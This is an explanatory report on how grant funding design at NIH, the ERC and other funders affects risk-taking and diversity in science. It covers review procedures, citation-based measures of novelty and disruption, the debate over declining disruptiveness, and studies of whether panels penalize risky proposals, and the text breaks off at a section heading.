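# How the Design of Research Funding Affects Risk-Taking and Diversity in Science

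## How research money is allocated and why its design might matter

Governments, charities and companies fund scientific research. Most academic scientists compete for this money by submitting proposals, which other scientists judge before a funder chooses which to support. Successful applicants usually receive a project grant, which pays for the research described in the proposal. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, awarded $35.3 billion in grants in fiscal 2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026).

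*Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) traces economists' standard case for subsidizing science to Kenneth Arrow. Markets produce too little knowledge because anyone can reuse it at almost no cost, because research may fail, and because discoveries help people who never paid for them. Patents and prizes also reward research, but patents steer it toward what buyers can afford, and a prize needs a clear definition of success. A grant pays for research before anyone knows what it will yield. The funder therefore has to choose among proposals from researchers who know more about their own projects than it does, and it cannot closely monitor how they use the money. Many features of a grant competition exist to manage those two problems. Researchers in metascience, the empirical study of how science works, study what other effects these features have, particularly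 whether they make research more cautious or more uniform.

### The path of one proposal

The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research, budgeted €594 million for an estimated 373 Starting Grants in its 2027 round (ERC, 2026). The call closed on 14 October 2026, and the ERC expects to sign grant agreements by 22 December 2027. A biologist who applied with an unusual idea about how cells repair themselves might therefore wait fourteen months for funding, and the idea must still be worth pursuing when the money arrives. ERC calls are open to any field, but other calls name a topic, which can push many applicants toward the same questions. Adams, Aklin and colleagues (2026) write in *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives* that NIH is now moving away from such calls and toward topics that researchers choose themselves.

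She then writes the application, which includes five pages on the idea, a longer part on methods, and a CV with up to ten research outputs. This takes a long time. Carnehl and colleagues cite a survey in which astronomers spent 116 hours on an average proposal. Applicants can become cautious at this stage, before any reviewer is involved. In *Funding Risky Research*, Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers (2021) point to the many American medical scientists on "soft money", whose salaries come from the grants they win and who may lose their jobs if they win none. These scientists have good reason to propose something safe if they believe that panels dislike risky projects, and that belief can shape what they write even if it is false.

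Next, at least three members of an NIH review panel, a group of outside experts, write critiques of each proposal and score its likely impact from 1 (best) to 9, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). The same score can reflect different expectations. One reviewer may expect a solid, modest result, another may expect probable failure with a small chance of something transformative, and both may give a 4. Reviewers also want evidence that the work is feasible, which favors projects that the applicant has already half completed. Reviewers of protein-structure proposals for one NIH institute used to say "No crystal, no grant," according to *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* (Stephan and Franzoni, 2023). To try to reduce this advantage, the ERC has since 2026 assessed feasibility only in the second of its two evaluation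 steps. Science|Business, a news outlet, found that ERC panels handle between 50 and 150 proposals on average and that some recent loads topped 250. Reviewers in a hurry may fall back on citation counts, which tend to favor established lines of work.

The experts compare views at the panel meeting. NIH panels generally discuss the better-scored half of their applications, then every member votes and NIH averages the votes. Under temporary rules in NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*, applications in the middle third are not discussed but can still be funded. An ERC panel takes at most 44 proposals into its second step and interviews the applicants. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also lead members to follow a confident or famous colleague, and a panel that seeks agreement will tend to drop proposals that split opinion. Work that falls between disciplines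 faces a further difficulty when panels are built around single disciplines.

The panel's judgments produce a ranking, and the funder normally rejects proposals below a certain score or rank, called the funding line. The ERC funds proposals in ranked order until the money runs out. At NIH, about half of the institutes used to set such lines, called paylines, but sometimes funded proposals below them or rejected proposals above them. NIH ended the practice in January 2026 (NIH, 2025). Staff now draft a funding plan that weighs scores against priorities, career stage and geography, and each institute's director decides. In August 2026, NIH proposed hiding the final scores even from its own staff, who would see only three broad categories. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that this would reduce peer review to an eligibility screen and shift influence to administrators.

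Grants have become harder to win. NIH funded 21.3% of research project applications in 2023 and 13.0% in 2025, when it made 8,161 awards from 62,592 applications. Success rates for ERC Starting Grants fell from 14.8% to 12.2% over the same two years. When about seven in eight proposals are rejected, a low score from one reviewer may be enough to pull a proposal's average below the funding cutoff.

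Funders can also shape the mix of topics through the rule they use to divide money among fields. The ERC divides each call's budget among its panels in proportion to the money that applicants request. Carnehl and colleagues use a model by Adda and Ottaviani to explain the effect of this rule. In the model, researchers apply only if their chance of winning justifies the effort. Weaker candidates have a better chance in a field where judgments are noisy, so more of them apply. The field's total request and budget then grow, which attracts still more applicants. In a field where applicants can predict decisions perfectly, those who expect to lose stay away, the budget shrinks, and the next-weakest applicants drop out, until in the limit nobody applies. Real fields lie between these extremes, but the rule moves money toward the subjects that panels judge least reliably.

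If the biologist wins, her host institution receives up to €1.5 million over at most five years, plus extra funds in some cases, and she must give the project half her working time. A researcher may hold only one Starting Grant in a career. Holders of the R01, NIH's standard grant for independent investigators, can instead compete for renewal at the end of each cycle, when a new panel sees what the last cycle produced. The need for publishable results within a few years gives scientists another reason to be cautious and avoid a question that may take ten.

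Each alternative to this procedure changes one or more of its steps. Person-based funding goes to a researcher, who may change direction without asking the funder. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, gives it for seven years at a time. Under partial randomization, the funder draws lots among proposals that have passed a quality check. Some funders, such as the US defense research agency DARPA, give program officers, the employees who run grant programs, discretion to fund proposals against the reviewers' ranking. Fast small grants get less scrutiny so that decisions can be made sooner. Under a past scheme at the California Institute of Technology, faculty sent the vice provost a short proposal, got an answer within days, and could receive $25,000 to $250,000 a year for two years.

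### Novelty, risk and two kinds of diversity

Novelty, risk and diversity can each occur without the others, though complaints about grant panels often treat them as one quality. Novelty is how far work departs from what scientists have done or combined before. Risk is how widely a project's possible outcomes vary, including the chance that it fails. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) illustrate the difference between novelty and risk with Marshall and Warren's 1984 claim that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The idea contradicted decades of medical opinion, but testing it was fairly simple. Marshall and Warren looked for the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some.

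The opposite case is James Allison, who spent years on an antibody meant to free the immune system to attack cancer. By the 2000s rival immunotherapies had disappointed, clinicians were skeptical and drug companies had lost interest. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, observe that the risk lay in continuing the same line of research. The drug won US approval in 2011, and Allison shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. A project can also have great value and little risk. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, the available techniques made eventual success almost certain, and only the time it would take was in doubt.

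Risk in research has several sources. An experiment may give a disappointing result, the team may fail to carry it out, a rival may publish first, or other scientists may take little interest in a correct result. The race to make insulin with recombinant DNA in the late 1970s carried little scientific risk in the view of those involved, but a high risk that a team would fail to carry out its experiments or that a rival would publish first.

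Topic diversity is how evenly a field's work is spread over different questions and approaches, so it describes a collection of projects rather than a single one. It is separate from risk-taking, since a hundred daring projects may all test the same hypothesis and a hundred routine ones may cover a hundred areas. Demographic diversity is variety in applicants' characteristics, such as age, sex or nationality. New kinds of applicants may bring new questions, but whether they do is an empirical question, and a funder can widen its pool of applicants without widening its range of topics.

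"Concentration" is also ambiguous. Recipient concentration is the share of a funder's or field's money that goes to a few researchers or groups. NIH addresses it by telling its institutes to consider how much NIH money an applicant already holds. Funder concentration is the share of a field's money that comes from a few independent decision-makers. American biomedicine is fairly concentrated by this measure. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite figures showing that NIH supplied 27% of the field's research funding in 2012 and nearly two-thirds of the public and philanthropic part. Either kind of concentration can occur without the other, since a dominant funder can spread its money over thousands of laboratories and a dozen independent funders can all back the same famous one.

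### Who should bear the risk

The main economic argument for funders to take risks is about portfolios, and it goes back to Arrow and Lind in 1970. Suppose a project has a one-in-ten chance of success. A scientist who stakes her job on it has a 90% chance of ending with nothing. A funder that backs *n* independent projects of this kind has a 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> probability of seeing no success. For 100 projects, that is about 1 in 38,000, and the funder can expect ten successes, with a standard deviation of three. It can therefore nearly ignore the spread of outcomes on any one project and look only at the average return. Failed research also rarely does harm. It usually leaves knowledge about where it was, and sometimes it teaches other scientists something, though the person who failed is seldom rewarded for that.

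This result depends heavily on the projects being independent. If all 100 rest on the same assumption, and that assumption has a one-in-ten chance of being right, the funder still has a 90% chance of getting nothing. Franzoni and colleagues add that most agencies do not manage portfolios anyway. They score proposals one by one and fund them from the top of the list down, and projects in one subdiscipline may share weaknesses that nobody has measured.

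There is also a reasonable argument for penalizing risk to some extent. A funder with a portfolio of projects can ignore the spread of outcomes, but not the expected value. A 10% chance of a result worth 100 has an expected value of 10, which beats the 8 from an 80% chance of a result worth 10. But scientists may overrate their own ideas, and if the true chance is 5%, the riskier project is worth only 5 and the funder should choose the safer one. A funder also can't assume that riskier projects have a higher expected value. In finance, prices adjust until risky assets offer higher expected returns, but Franzoni and Stephan point out that science has no such mechanism. Public agencies also answer to politicians, who may not tolerate a long run of failures.

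So a finding that panels mark down risky work would not by itself show that they are wrong to do so. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest judging whether the penalty is too large by checking whether it is heavier for young researchers and new fields. A heavier penalty there is hard to defend, because funders know least about what those projects might be worth and would learn the most from trying them.

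### Telling causes apart

Suppose that a funder gives twenty scientists long grants that they may redirect as they like. Over five years they write four unusual papers each, while eighty colleagues on ordinary grants write one each. One explanation is that the funder picked the twenty most adventurous people, who would have written four under any grant. That is a selection effect, and extending the scheme to everyone would not increase the number of unusual papers. Or perhaps all hundred would have written one paper on ordinary grants, and the freedom led the twenty to write more. That is an incentive effect, and extending the scheme might quadruple the output of unusual papers. Both explanations fit the same averages, so comparing the two groups' output cannot show which is right. Stephan and Franzoni raise this problem about the best-known comparison in the field, between Howard Hughes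 investigators and NIH grantees. Self-selection adds to the problem, because a scheme's terms influence who applies.

Researchers have several ways to separate the effect of a funding design from existing differences between the groups being compared. The cleanest is a randomized trial, in which chance decides which researchers get which funding terms, or which reviewers see which proposal. With enough cases, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the treatment. Funders have seldom been willing to allocate real money this way.

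Researchers can also estimate a grant's effect by comparing proposals just above and just below the funding line. These proposals are nearly equal in quality, but only those above the line get money, so the difference in later results approximates the effect of the grant. The estimate holds only for borderline proposals and is of little use for judging the effect on the best ones. The method also requires a funder that mostly follows its funding line, so NIH's retreat from paylines makes future studies of this kind harder.

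When a funder changes its rules in one program but not in another, researchers can compare results before and after the change, using the unchanged program as a control group. If the number of unusual papers rises from 10 to 14 in the changed program and from 10 to 12 in the other, they attribute two of the additional papers to the new rule, assuming that both programs would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A matched comparison pairs each grantee with a scientist who had a different kind of grant but is similar in other ways, usually field, career stage and publication record. Of these designs, it protects least against selection effects, because the variables used for matching may not capture a scientist's willingness to take risks.

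Survey experiments ask people to choose between invented cases whose features the researcher varies. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) used this method in *Choose Your Moments* to learn how active biomedical scientists weigh disagreement among a proposal's reviewers. It isolates one feature at a time, but the choices do not affect real funding. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied real NIH renewal decisions, but could not assign risk at random. They also lacked the rejected applications, which NIH does not normally release to outside researchers, so they could not see the proposals that a cautious panel would have been most likely to turn away.

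## How novelty, risk and diversity are measured

To compare funding schemes, researchers have to quantify the work each one supports. Most measures use papers' reference lists and the citations they later receive, because databases hold both for tens of millions of papers. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) point out in *The geography of novel and atypical research* that a paper's novelty is fixed once it is finished, whereas its impact depends on how other scientists respond. Researchers can therefore measure novelty as soon as a paper appears, by comparing it with earlier work, but they can measure disruption and citation outcomes only after later work has been published.

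### Unusual and first-time combinations

Most novelty measures treat new knowledge as a fresh combination of old pieces. In the best-known one, which Uzzi and colleagues proposed in 2013, the pieces are academic journals. A paper that cites both a physics journal and a nursing journal has combined that pair. Uzzi's team compared how often each pair occurs in reference lists with how often it would occur if scientists cited at random:

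*z* = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

Suppose random citing would produce a pair of journals 100 times, with a standard deviation of 20, and the pair occurs 40 times. Its *z*-score is −3, so the pair is unusual. A paper that cites many journals contains many pairs, so Uzzi's team used the median score to measure the paper's conventionality and the 10th percentile to measure its novelty, with lower scores meaning more novelty. A paper can be both if most of its pairs are familiar and a few are very unusual, and such papers were the most likely to become breakthroughs. Ke and colleagues reproduced the link with later impact in almost 38 million papers from another database.

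Wang, Veugelers and Stephan published an alternative in 2017. They looked for pairs that no earlier paper had made, and gave more weight to pairs of journals that are far apart:

novelty = sum of (1 − cosine similarity) over all new pairs

The cosine similarity of two journals is near 1 if papers tend to cite them alongside the same other journals, and 0 if there is no overlap. A new pair with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.1 to a paper's novelty, while one with a similarity of 0.2 adds 0.8. A pair that already appears in five earlier papers adds nothing, even though its *z*-score may be very low. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly with the length of a reference list. For example, 20 journals form 190 pairs and 40 form 780.

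Journals are a rough stand-in for areas of knowledge. *Accompanying process evaluation of FWF's Emerging Fields* (Kolarz, Vingre and colleagues, 2024) notes that publishers often start journals for business reasons, which creates new journal pairs without any new ideas. Books and conference papers can also drop out of the calculation. Ke and colleagues had to ignore about 10% of references for this reason, and the loss is probably larger in computer science, where much of the main work appears in conference papers. A new answer to an old question may also look conventional because it draws on the same journals as the old answer.

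Other measures use a paper's words instead of its references. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020) dated each idea in biomedicine by the year its word or phrase first appeared in print, then used these dates to estimate the age of the ideas in NIH-funded papers. Under this method, an old idea with a new name counts as new. Bishop (2026), in *Trust in data*, uses the study as an example in arguing that an analysis can be reproduced perfectly and still be wrong if the data are flawed or the method doesn't suit the question.

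A more recent approach uses text embeddings. A language model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The distance between texts *a* and *b* is then

distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The distance between the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Embeddings handle synonyms better than counts of new pairs. In an example from Kolarz and colleagues, one scientist combines "deep learning" with "immunotherapy" for the first time, and another later combines "artificial neural networks" with "immunotherapy". Both count as new pairs, though the two ideas are nearly the same. But an embedding only shows that a text is unlike other texts. Muddled or eccentric writing can also be far from everything else, and one decisive new claim in an otherwise standard text may barely change its vector.

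### The disruption index

Funk and Owen-Smith introduced the disruption index for patents in 2017, and Wu and colleagues applied it to research papers in 2019, according to Bornmann et al. (2024), in *In search of innovative potential*. The reasoning behind it is that if a paper replaces earlier work, later authors will cite the paper and stop citing what it was built on. For any paper, let *F* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *R* the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Then

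disruption = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

Suppose that, of ten such later papers, six cite only the paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only the references. The index is then (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. It runs from −1, when every later paper cites both the paper and its references, to 1, when every later paper cites only the paper. Researchers usually count only citations from the first five years after publication.

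The index can change for reasons that have little to do with disruption. If the paper in the example also cites a popular statistical method, and 990 other papers cite that method, *R* rises from 2 to 992 and the score falls from 0.4 to 0.004. Some researchers leave *R* out to avoid this, which would give 4/8, or 0.5. The index also ignores how much influence a paper has, so a paper with a single citation can score 1. A high score may also only mean that later authors did not know the older literature.

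Missing data cause a more serious problem. If a database is missing the reference list of the paper in the example, all eight papers that cite it seem to do so without citing its references, and the two that cite only its references drop out of the calculation. The score rises from 0.4 to 8/8, or 1. Any paper without recorded references scores 1 if someone cites it within the period counted, and has no score if nobody does. Some studies, including *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026), therefore leave such papers out.

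### Has science become less disruptive?

In 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* that the average disruption score had fallen steeply across about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, put the drop at around 90% between 1945 and 2010, and note that the Trump administration cites the 2023 study in a policy paper on restructuring American research funding.

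Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that references missing from the data caused most of this fall. A bug in plotting software had left 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 out of the 2023 study's score distribution charts, though its trend lines included them. When the critics removed them, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. The 2023 study's paper data came from Web of Science, a commercial database, and could not be shared, so the critics examined papers in an open database, SciSciNet. There, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references, and such papers became rarer over time. The critics then checked a random sample of the original documents and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references.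 In their view, the measured decline is mostly due to databases getting better at recording references.

*Nature* published the critique and a reply together on 12 August 2026. In an earlier version of the reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) looked up the critics' 100 sampled papers in Web of Science. The database held 48 of them and had recorded the references of 45, and the 2023 study had excluded the other three. They also found that a fifth of the critics' SciSciNet records that they could match to another database were not research but items that naturally cite nothing, including editorials, obituaries and children's books by Dr. Seuss. This answers the claim about database errors well, at least for papers. It does not explain why the trend in Web of Science itself nearly disappeared without the papers that scored 1, although removing them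 also discards any that truly were that disruptive.

A better test keeps those papers and adjusts statistically for having no references. Holst and colleagues did this and concluded that the decline for papers disappeared. Park and colleagues ran the same model on their original data and found that a decline of 0.082 remained for papers between 1945 and 2010, and one of 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. With more than 22 million papers, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the argument is about size. The remaining decline for papers is a small part of the original one, but it is large compared with the usual differences between papers. Most papers score close to zero on the scale from −1 to 1, so a gain of 0.082 would lift a mid-ranked paper to the 93rd percentile. It is also nearly the gap between the average paper, at 0.040, and the average Nobel-winning paper,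 at 0.131.

The two sides also disagree about what a simulation shows. Holst and colleagues shuffled citations at random, keeping each paper's number of references and citations, and the shuffled network showed nearly the same decline. Park and colleagues reply that shuffling largely preserves *R*, so the real and shuffled curves would look alike in any case. When they leave *R* out, the real curve falls and the shuffled one stays flat. The flat curve is weak evidence because later papers in a shuffled network will hardly ever cite both a paper and its references, so without *R* nearly every paper should score close to 1, whatever its year.

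Park and colleagues also count nearly 100 studies that found a decline. The inventory *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) includes one study of 463,000 physics papers and another of radiology. Many of these studies use versions of the same index and may share its faults, so the ones that use text or economic data are more informative. However, *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) found that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980. Both findings can be true, because the number of disruptive works can rise while their share falls. If a field goes from 10 disruptive papers in 1,000 to 20 in 10,000, the number doubles but the share drops from 1% to 0.2%.

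Holst and colleagues have continued the dispute with a further reply online, and VUB, the Brussels university where most of them work, reports that "almost the entire decline" disappears after correction. The title of their *Nature* article says only that errors "can partially drive" it. Most plausibly, missing references exaggerated the fall but some decline in the index remains, part of which may come from changes in how scientists cite. Funk also has doubts about citation data, which he calls "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure" (quoted in Curry, 2026, *Meta Morsels 3*). Even a real decline would not show that grant panels caused it, especially since the scores of patents fell as well.

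### Citation spread and late recognition

Risk means that outcomes vary widely, so some researchers measure it by the spread of citations. Azoulay and Greenblatt rank each paper from a grant by citations against other papers of the same age, then subtract the lowest percentile from the highest. A grant whose papers reach the 98th, 60th and 5th percentiles scores 93, and one whose papers reach the 70th, 60th and 55th scores 15. They apply this measure to NIH renewals, along with the disruption index and two other risk measures that count new or rare pairs of subject keywords.

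This spread grows with the number of papers, even if nothing else changes, so a fair comparison has to adjust for that number. If papers landed on percentiles at random, two papers would be 33 points apart on average, and the best and worst of ten would be 82 points apart. The measure also captures failure poorly, because it treats a rarely cited paper as a failed one. As Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge, projects that truly fail are more likely to stay unpublished. Their sample leaves out grants without publications, and the measure needs at least two papers, so it misses some of the worst failures. A risky project with a one-in-ten chance of a breakthrough will also usually produce nothing remarkable, which makes it hard to tell from a dull one. Comparing the spread across many grants helps, but some of that spread will come from differences between the researchers who hold them.

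Novel work seems to have more variable results, but the evidence is mixed on whether it is cited more on average. Kolarz and colleagues cite a study by Machado (2021) in which highly novel papers had more citations on average and a wider spread. Ke and colleagues describe a study of patents by Fleming (2001) in which unfamiliar combinations also had a wider spread, but fewer citations on average.

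The results also depend on how long researchers wait before counting citations. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that novel papers were less likely than others to be highly cited in the first few years, but more likely to be in the long run. Novel papers also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors, whose recent articles receive fewer citations on average. Scientists may resist a finding that conflicts with what they believe, and some will need time to learn the methods needed to build on it. Azoulay and Greenblatt give the example of Judah Folkman's early research on how tumors grow blood vessels, which few scientists were willing to take up for over a decade.

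Suppose a routine paper receives ten citations a year for five years and then none, while a novel one receives two a year for five years and then twenty a year for ten. After five years the routine paper leads by 50 to 10. After fifteen, the novel one leads by 210 to 50. A funder that judged a new scheme by its citations after five years would conclude that supporting the novel paper had been a mistake. Counting citations over a longer period avoids this error, but by then the funder may have changed or closed the scheme.

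### Counting topics

A common measure of topic diversity squares each topic's share of the work, adds the squares and divides one by the sum:

effective topics = 1 / (sum of squared shares)

If three topics have 50%, 30% and 20% of a field's projects, the squares of their shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Dividing 1 by that sum gives 2.63, so the field is as diverse as one with 2.63 topics of equal size. Three equal shares would give exactly 3. The sum of squares can also measure how concentrated a funder's budget is among its grantees, using each grantee's share of the budget.

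The number of effective topics depends on how a classification divides the field. If it treats the two smaller topics as one, the same field has two equal halves and only 2 effective topics. The formula also treats all topics as equally different, so three variants of one technique count as much as three unrelated approaches. Small new lines of work barely change the result. If the largest topic loses one percentage point to ten new topics with 0.1% each, the number of effective topics rises only from 2.63 to 2.70, although the field now has thirteen topics instead of three. A funder that wants to keep neglected ideas alive would need to count such ideas separately.

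### Measuring the proposals themselves

Measures based on publications leave out the proposals a panel turned down, so they can't show whether a low share of novel papers is due to the panel's choices or to a shortage of novel proposals. If 50 of 100 proposals are novel, and the panel funds 5 of those and 15 of the others, a quarter of the funded projects are novel. The share would also be a quarter if only 25 of the 100 proposals were novel and the panel showed no preference.

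Kolarz and colleagues could tell these apart because the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) gave them the proposals. Its Emerging Fields program offers teams €3 million to €6 million for unusually original research, and it funded 5 of the 45 applications to its first call. The evaluators counted new pairs of journals in each proposal's references. They also used software to identify scientific concepts in the text, and counted pairs of concepts that had never appeared together in OpenAlex, a large open database of publications. They used embeddings to measure how far each proposal was from earlier work. For comparison, they applied the same measures to the ten most similar proposals submitted for FWF's standard project grants.

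The Emerging Fields proposals averaged 105 new journal pairs, compared with 38 in the benchmark, and 7 new concept pairs, compared with 4. Their embedding distances were also larger. These results agree with a survey of the outside experts who reviewed the 24 proposals that passed the first stage, in which about 60% rated the proposal they had read as more original than others they had reviewed.

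The gap in journal pairs probably overstates the difference. A pair counted as new if it was absent from a pool made up of the proposal's own references, similar papers and the papers those cite, so it could be common elsewhere in science. Longer reference lists also produce more pairs, and FWF had not made clear whether the three-page summaries for the first stage should include references. The embedding measure used the distance to the most remote paper in the pool and the variation in distances, but a proposal can be far from one paper and almost identical to another. Distance to the nearest earlier paper would be a better test of whether someone had already had the idea.

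The evaluators also checked whether the first stage, in which a jury read only the summaries, had filtered out novelty. Proposals that passed had more new journal pairs than rejected ones (119 against 93), but fewer new concept pairs (6 against 8) and slightly smaller embedding distances. The evaluators found no sign of a bias against novel ideas or of a strong preference for them, but with only 45 proposals, they could easily have missed a moderate bias in either direction.

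## Whether review panels penalize novel and risky proposals

Unlike the Austrian evaluation, most larger studies have found that novel or risky research is at a disadvantage. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews work on American and European funders and concludes that the evidence points this way "consistently", which is slightly too strong. The studies measure different things, one of the largest found that novelty helped, and hardly any can show that a panel rejected work it should have funded.

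### Where caution could come from

A reviewer working alone may distrust ideas far from what she knows, or give a proposal's weaknesses more weight than its strengths. When reviewers compare their views, criticism may sway them more than praise. Experiments have tested all three possibilities.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied reviewers who worked alone in a grant competition at Harvard Medical School. They recruited 142 faculty members to evaluate 150 proposals and randomly assigned about 15 to each, which produced 2,130 evaluations. They measured a proposal's novelty by the extent to which it combined subject keywords that no earlier paper in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers, had combined. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. If a funder supports the best 13% of proposals, a drop of that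 size is enough to move a proposal from the top 10% to just outside the funded group. Franzoni and Veugelers add that the most novel proposals drove the result, so moderately novel proposals may face little penalty.

Random assignment rules out the possibility that novel proposals happened to go to harsher evaluators. But the novel proposals may still have been weaker than the others, for example because they were less developed, and the researchers could only adjust for such differences statistically.

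Reviewers' unfamiliarity with a proposal's field can't fully explain the penalty for novelty. Ke and colleagues note that reviewers may misunderstand ideas beyond their own expertise. But the evaluators at Harvard also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own fields, perhaps because experts find more faults in work they know well.

Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, gave reviewers invented comments attributed to a proposal's main reviewers, and varied the level and source of the risks and weaknesses described. These risks predicted the participants' scores more strongly than the proposal's strengths did. Participants' own tolerance for risk did not predict their scores, although their general leniency did. This suggests that recruiting more risk-tolerant reviewers might not help risky proposals much. However, the participants never read a full proposal and no money was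 at stake, so a risk that stood out in a short comment may have had more influence than it would in a real review. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a similar result from a separate analysis of reviewers' scores on individual criteria, in which a proposal's methods counted about twice as much as its potential impact.

Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested whether evaluators become harsher after seeing others' low scores. In two grant competitions, 369 evaluators from seven universities assessed 97 projects, producing 761 evaluator-project pairs. After scoring a project, evaluators saw scores from others, which the researchers had set to be higher or lower than their own. Evaluators lowered their scores after seeing lower ones by more than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Their written explanations suggest this was because those who saw lower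 scores went looking for weaknesses, while those who saw similar or higher scores more often wrote about confidence in their own judgment.

This asymmetry hurts proposals that divide opinion. Suppose two reviewers give one proposal 8 and 4 out of 10, and both give another 6, so the averages are equal. If the reviewers of the first proposal see each other's scores, and the higher scorer drops by two points while the lower scorer rises by one, its average falls to 5.5 and it loses to the second. But Lane and colleagues did not show that novel projects divide opinion more than others do, so the experiment provides little evidence about how panels treat novelty.

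At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, reviewers score proposals independently before a panel meets to recommend winners. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, a study by Feliciani and colleagues covering ten years of the foundation's records found that individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panel meetings, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than conventional ones with the same average score, in the same call and with the same budget. The foundation funded 21.4% of proposals on average.

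The Danish penalty is modest, and it arose at a different stage from the one at Harvard, where evaluators marked down novelty before any discussion. It fits with *Choose Your Moments*, the survey experiment in which biomedical scientists, unlike most agencies, tended to count disagreement among reviewers in a proposal's favor. Some of the caution may therefore come from how panels reach decisions rather than from what their members want.

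### Risk and the renewal of NIH grants

These studies concern novelty or the way reviewers react to one another. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied risk itself, using 103,164 cycles of R01 and similar NIH grants from 1980 to 2015, held by 37,222 investigators. NIH renewed 45.2% of them. Azoulay and Greenblatt estimated how the probability of renewal varied with the riskiness of the work that the grant had just supported:

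probability of renewal = *a* + *b* × risk + controls

The controls include the investigator's age, sex, degree, past citations and past funding, the institution's NIH funding, the grant's length, the year, and the institute and panel that handled the grant. If *b* is negative, NIH renewed risky grants less often than safer ones that were similar in these respects.

They measured risk in four ways. The first two were the spread of citations among a grant's papers and the score of its most disruptive paper. The other two used the keywords that professional indexers assign to each paper. "Pivoting" is the share of keyword pairs that the investigator had not used in the previous five years. "Standing out" is the share of pairs that did not appear in the abstract of any other proposal funded by the same institute and panel that year.

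The table shows percentage-point differences in renewal rates, taken from the February 2025 version of the study. The middle group is everyone between the safest and riskiest tenths. The adjusted columns also control for how many papers the investigator published during the grant and in which journals.

| Measure of risk | Riskiest minus safest | Adjusted for output | Riskiest minus middle | Adjusted for output |
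|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation spread | −9.5 | −4.3 | −4.4 | −2.1 |
| Disruption | −11.1 | −4.6 | −2.2 | +0.8 |
| Pivoting | −6.9 | −9.2 | −2.8 | −4.7 |
| Standing out | −4.0 | −3.0 | −1.3 | −1.9 |

Before the adjustment, NIH renewed the riskiest grants 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points less often than the safest. The "tenths" for disruption are based on a comparison with all PubMed papers from the same year, so they don't each contain a tenth of the grants. The penalty was fairly stable over time and appeared across NIH's institutes.

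It is hard to say whether the estimates are better with or without the adjustment for publication records. Without it, a panel that dislikes thin publication records may look as if it dislikes risk. But risky work can itself lead to fewer or less prominent papers, so the adjustment may also remove part of the penalty that Azoulay and Greenblatt want to measure. The adjustment matters most for disruption. After it, the most disruptive grants did slightly better than the middle group, and the remaining gap comes entirely from an advantage for the least disruptive grants.

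The result for pivoting is the most robust, since the gap grows after the adjustment. The renewal penalty was about as large for investigators whose original abstracts had already departed from their earlier work, even though NIH had approved that change of direction. This suggests that panels were not just punishing people for drifting away from what they had promised to do.

A deeper problem is that the study infers risk from results. If a panel declines to renew a grant because the work went badly, it is penalizing failure rather than the earlier decision to take a risk. In the abstract of a revised version, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk-taking as a choice made in advance, and they again report lower renewal rates for riskier work on all four measures. Of these, pivoting and standing out are closer to a choice, but citation spread and disruption depend on how the work turned out and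 how other scientists received it.

Azoulay and Greenblatt call their estimate a lower bound because the sample leaves out rejected applications, which may have been the riskiest. That is reasonable only if no unmeasured difference between risky and safe grants inflates the estimate. By one standard calculation, such differences would have to matter more than all the measured ones to account for the gaps. Azoulay and Greenblatt still describe their results as correlations, not as the causal effect of taking risks.

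A grant can also end because its holder never applied for renewal, but this probably explains little of the gap. In 2015, NIH approved 34.5% of renewal applications for grants of this type, and 35.9% of all the grants in the sample won renewal. The second figure would almost certainly be much lower if most investigators had not applied.

Azoulay and Greenblatt also measured a grant's novelty, as the share of its keyword pairs that had first appeared anywhere in PubMed within the past three years. NIH, which asks reviewers to score innovation, was more likely to renew grants that were more novel, by about as much as it was less likely to renew risky ones. Accounting for novelty hardly changed the penalties for risk. Novelty was not strongly correlated with risk, at −0.07 for citation spread and 0.32 for pivoting. A scientist who applies a fashionable new technique to her usual problem, for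 example, scores well on novelty without taking much risk.

### Scientists with a record of novel work

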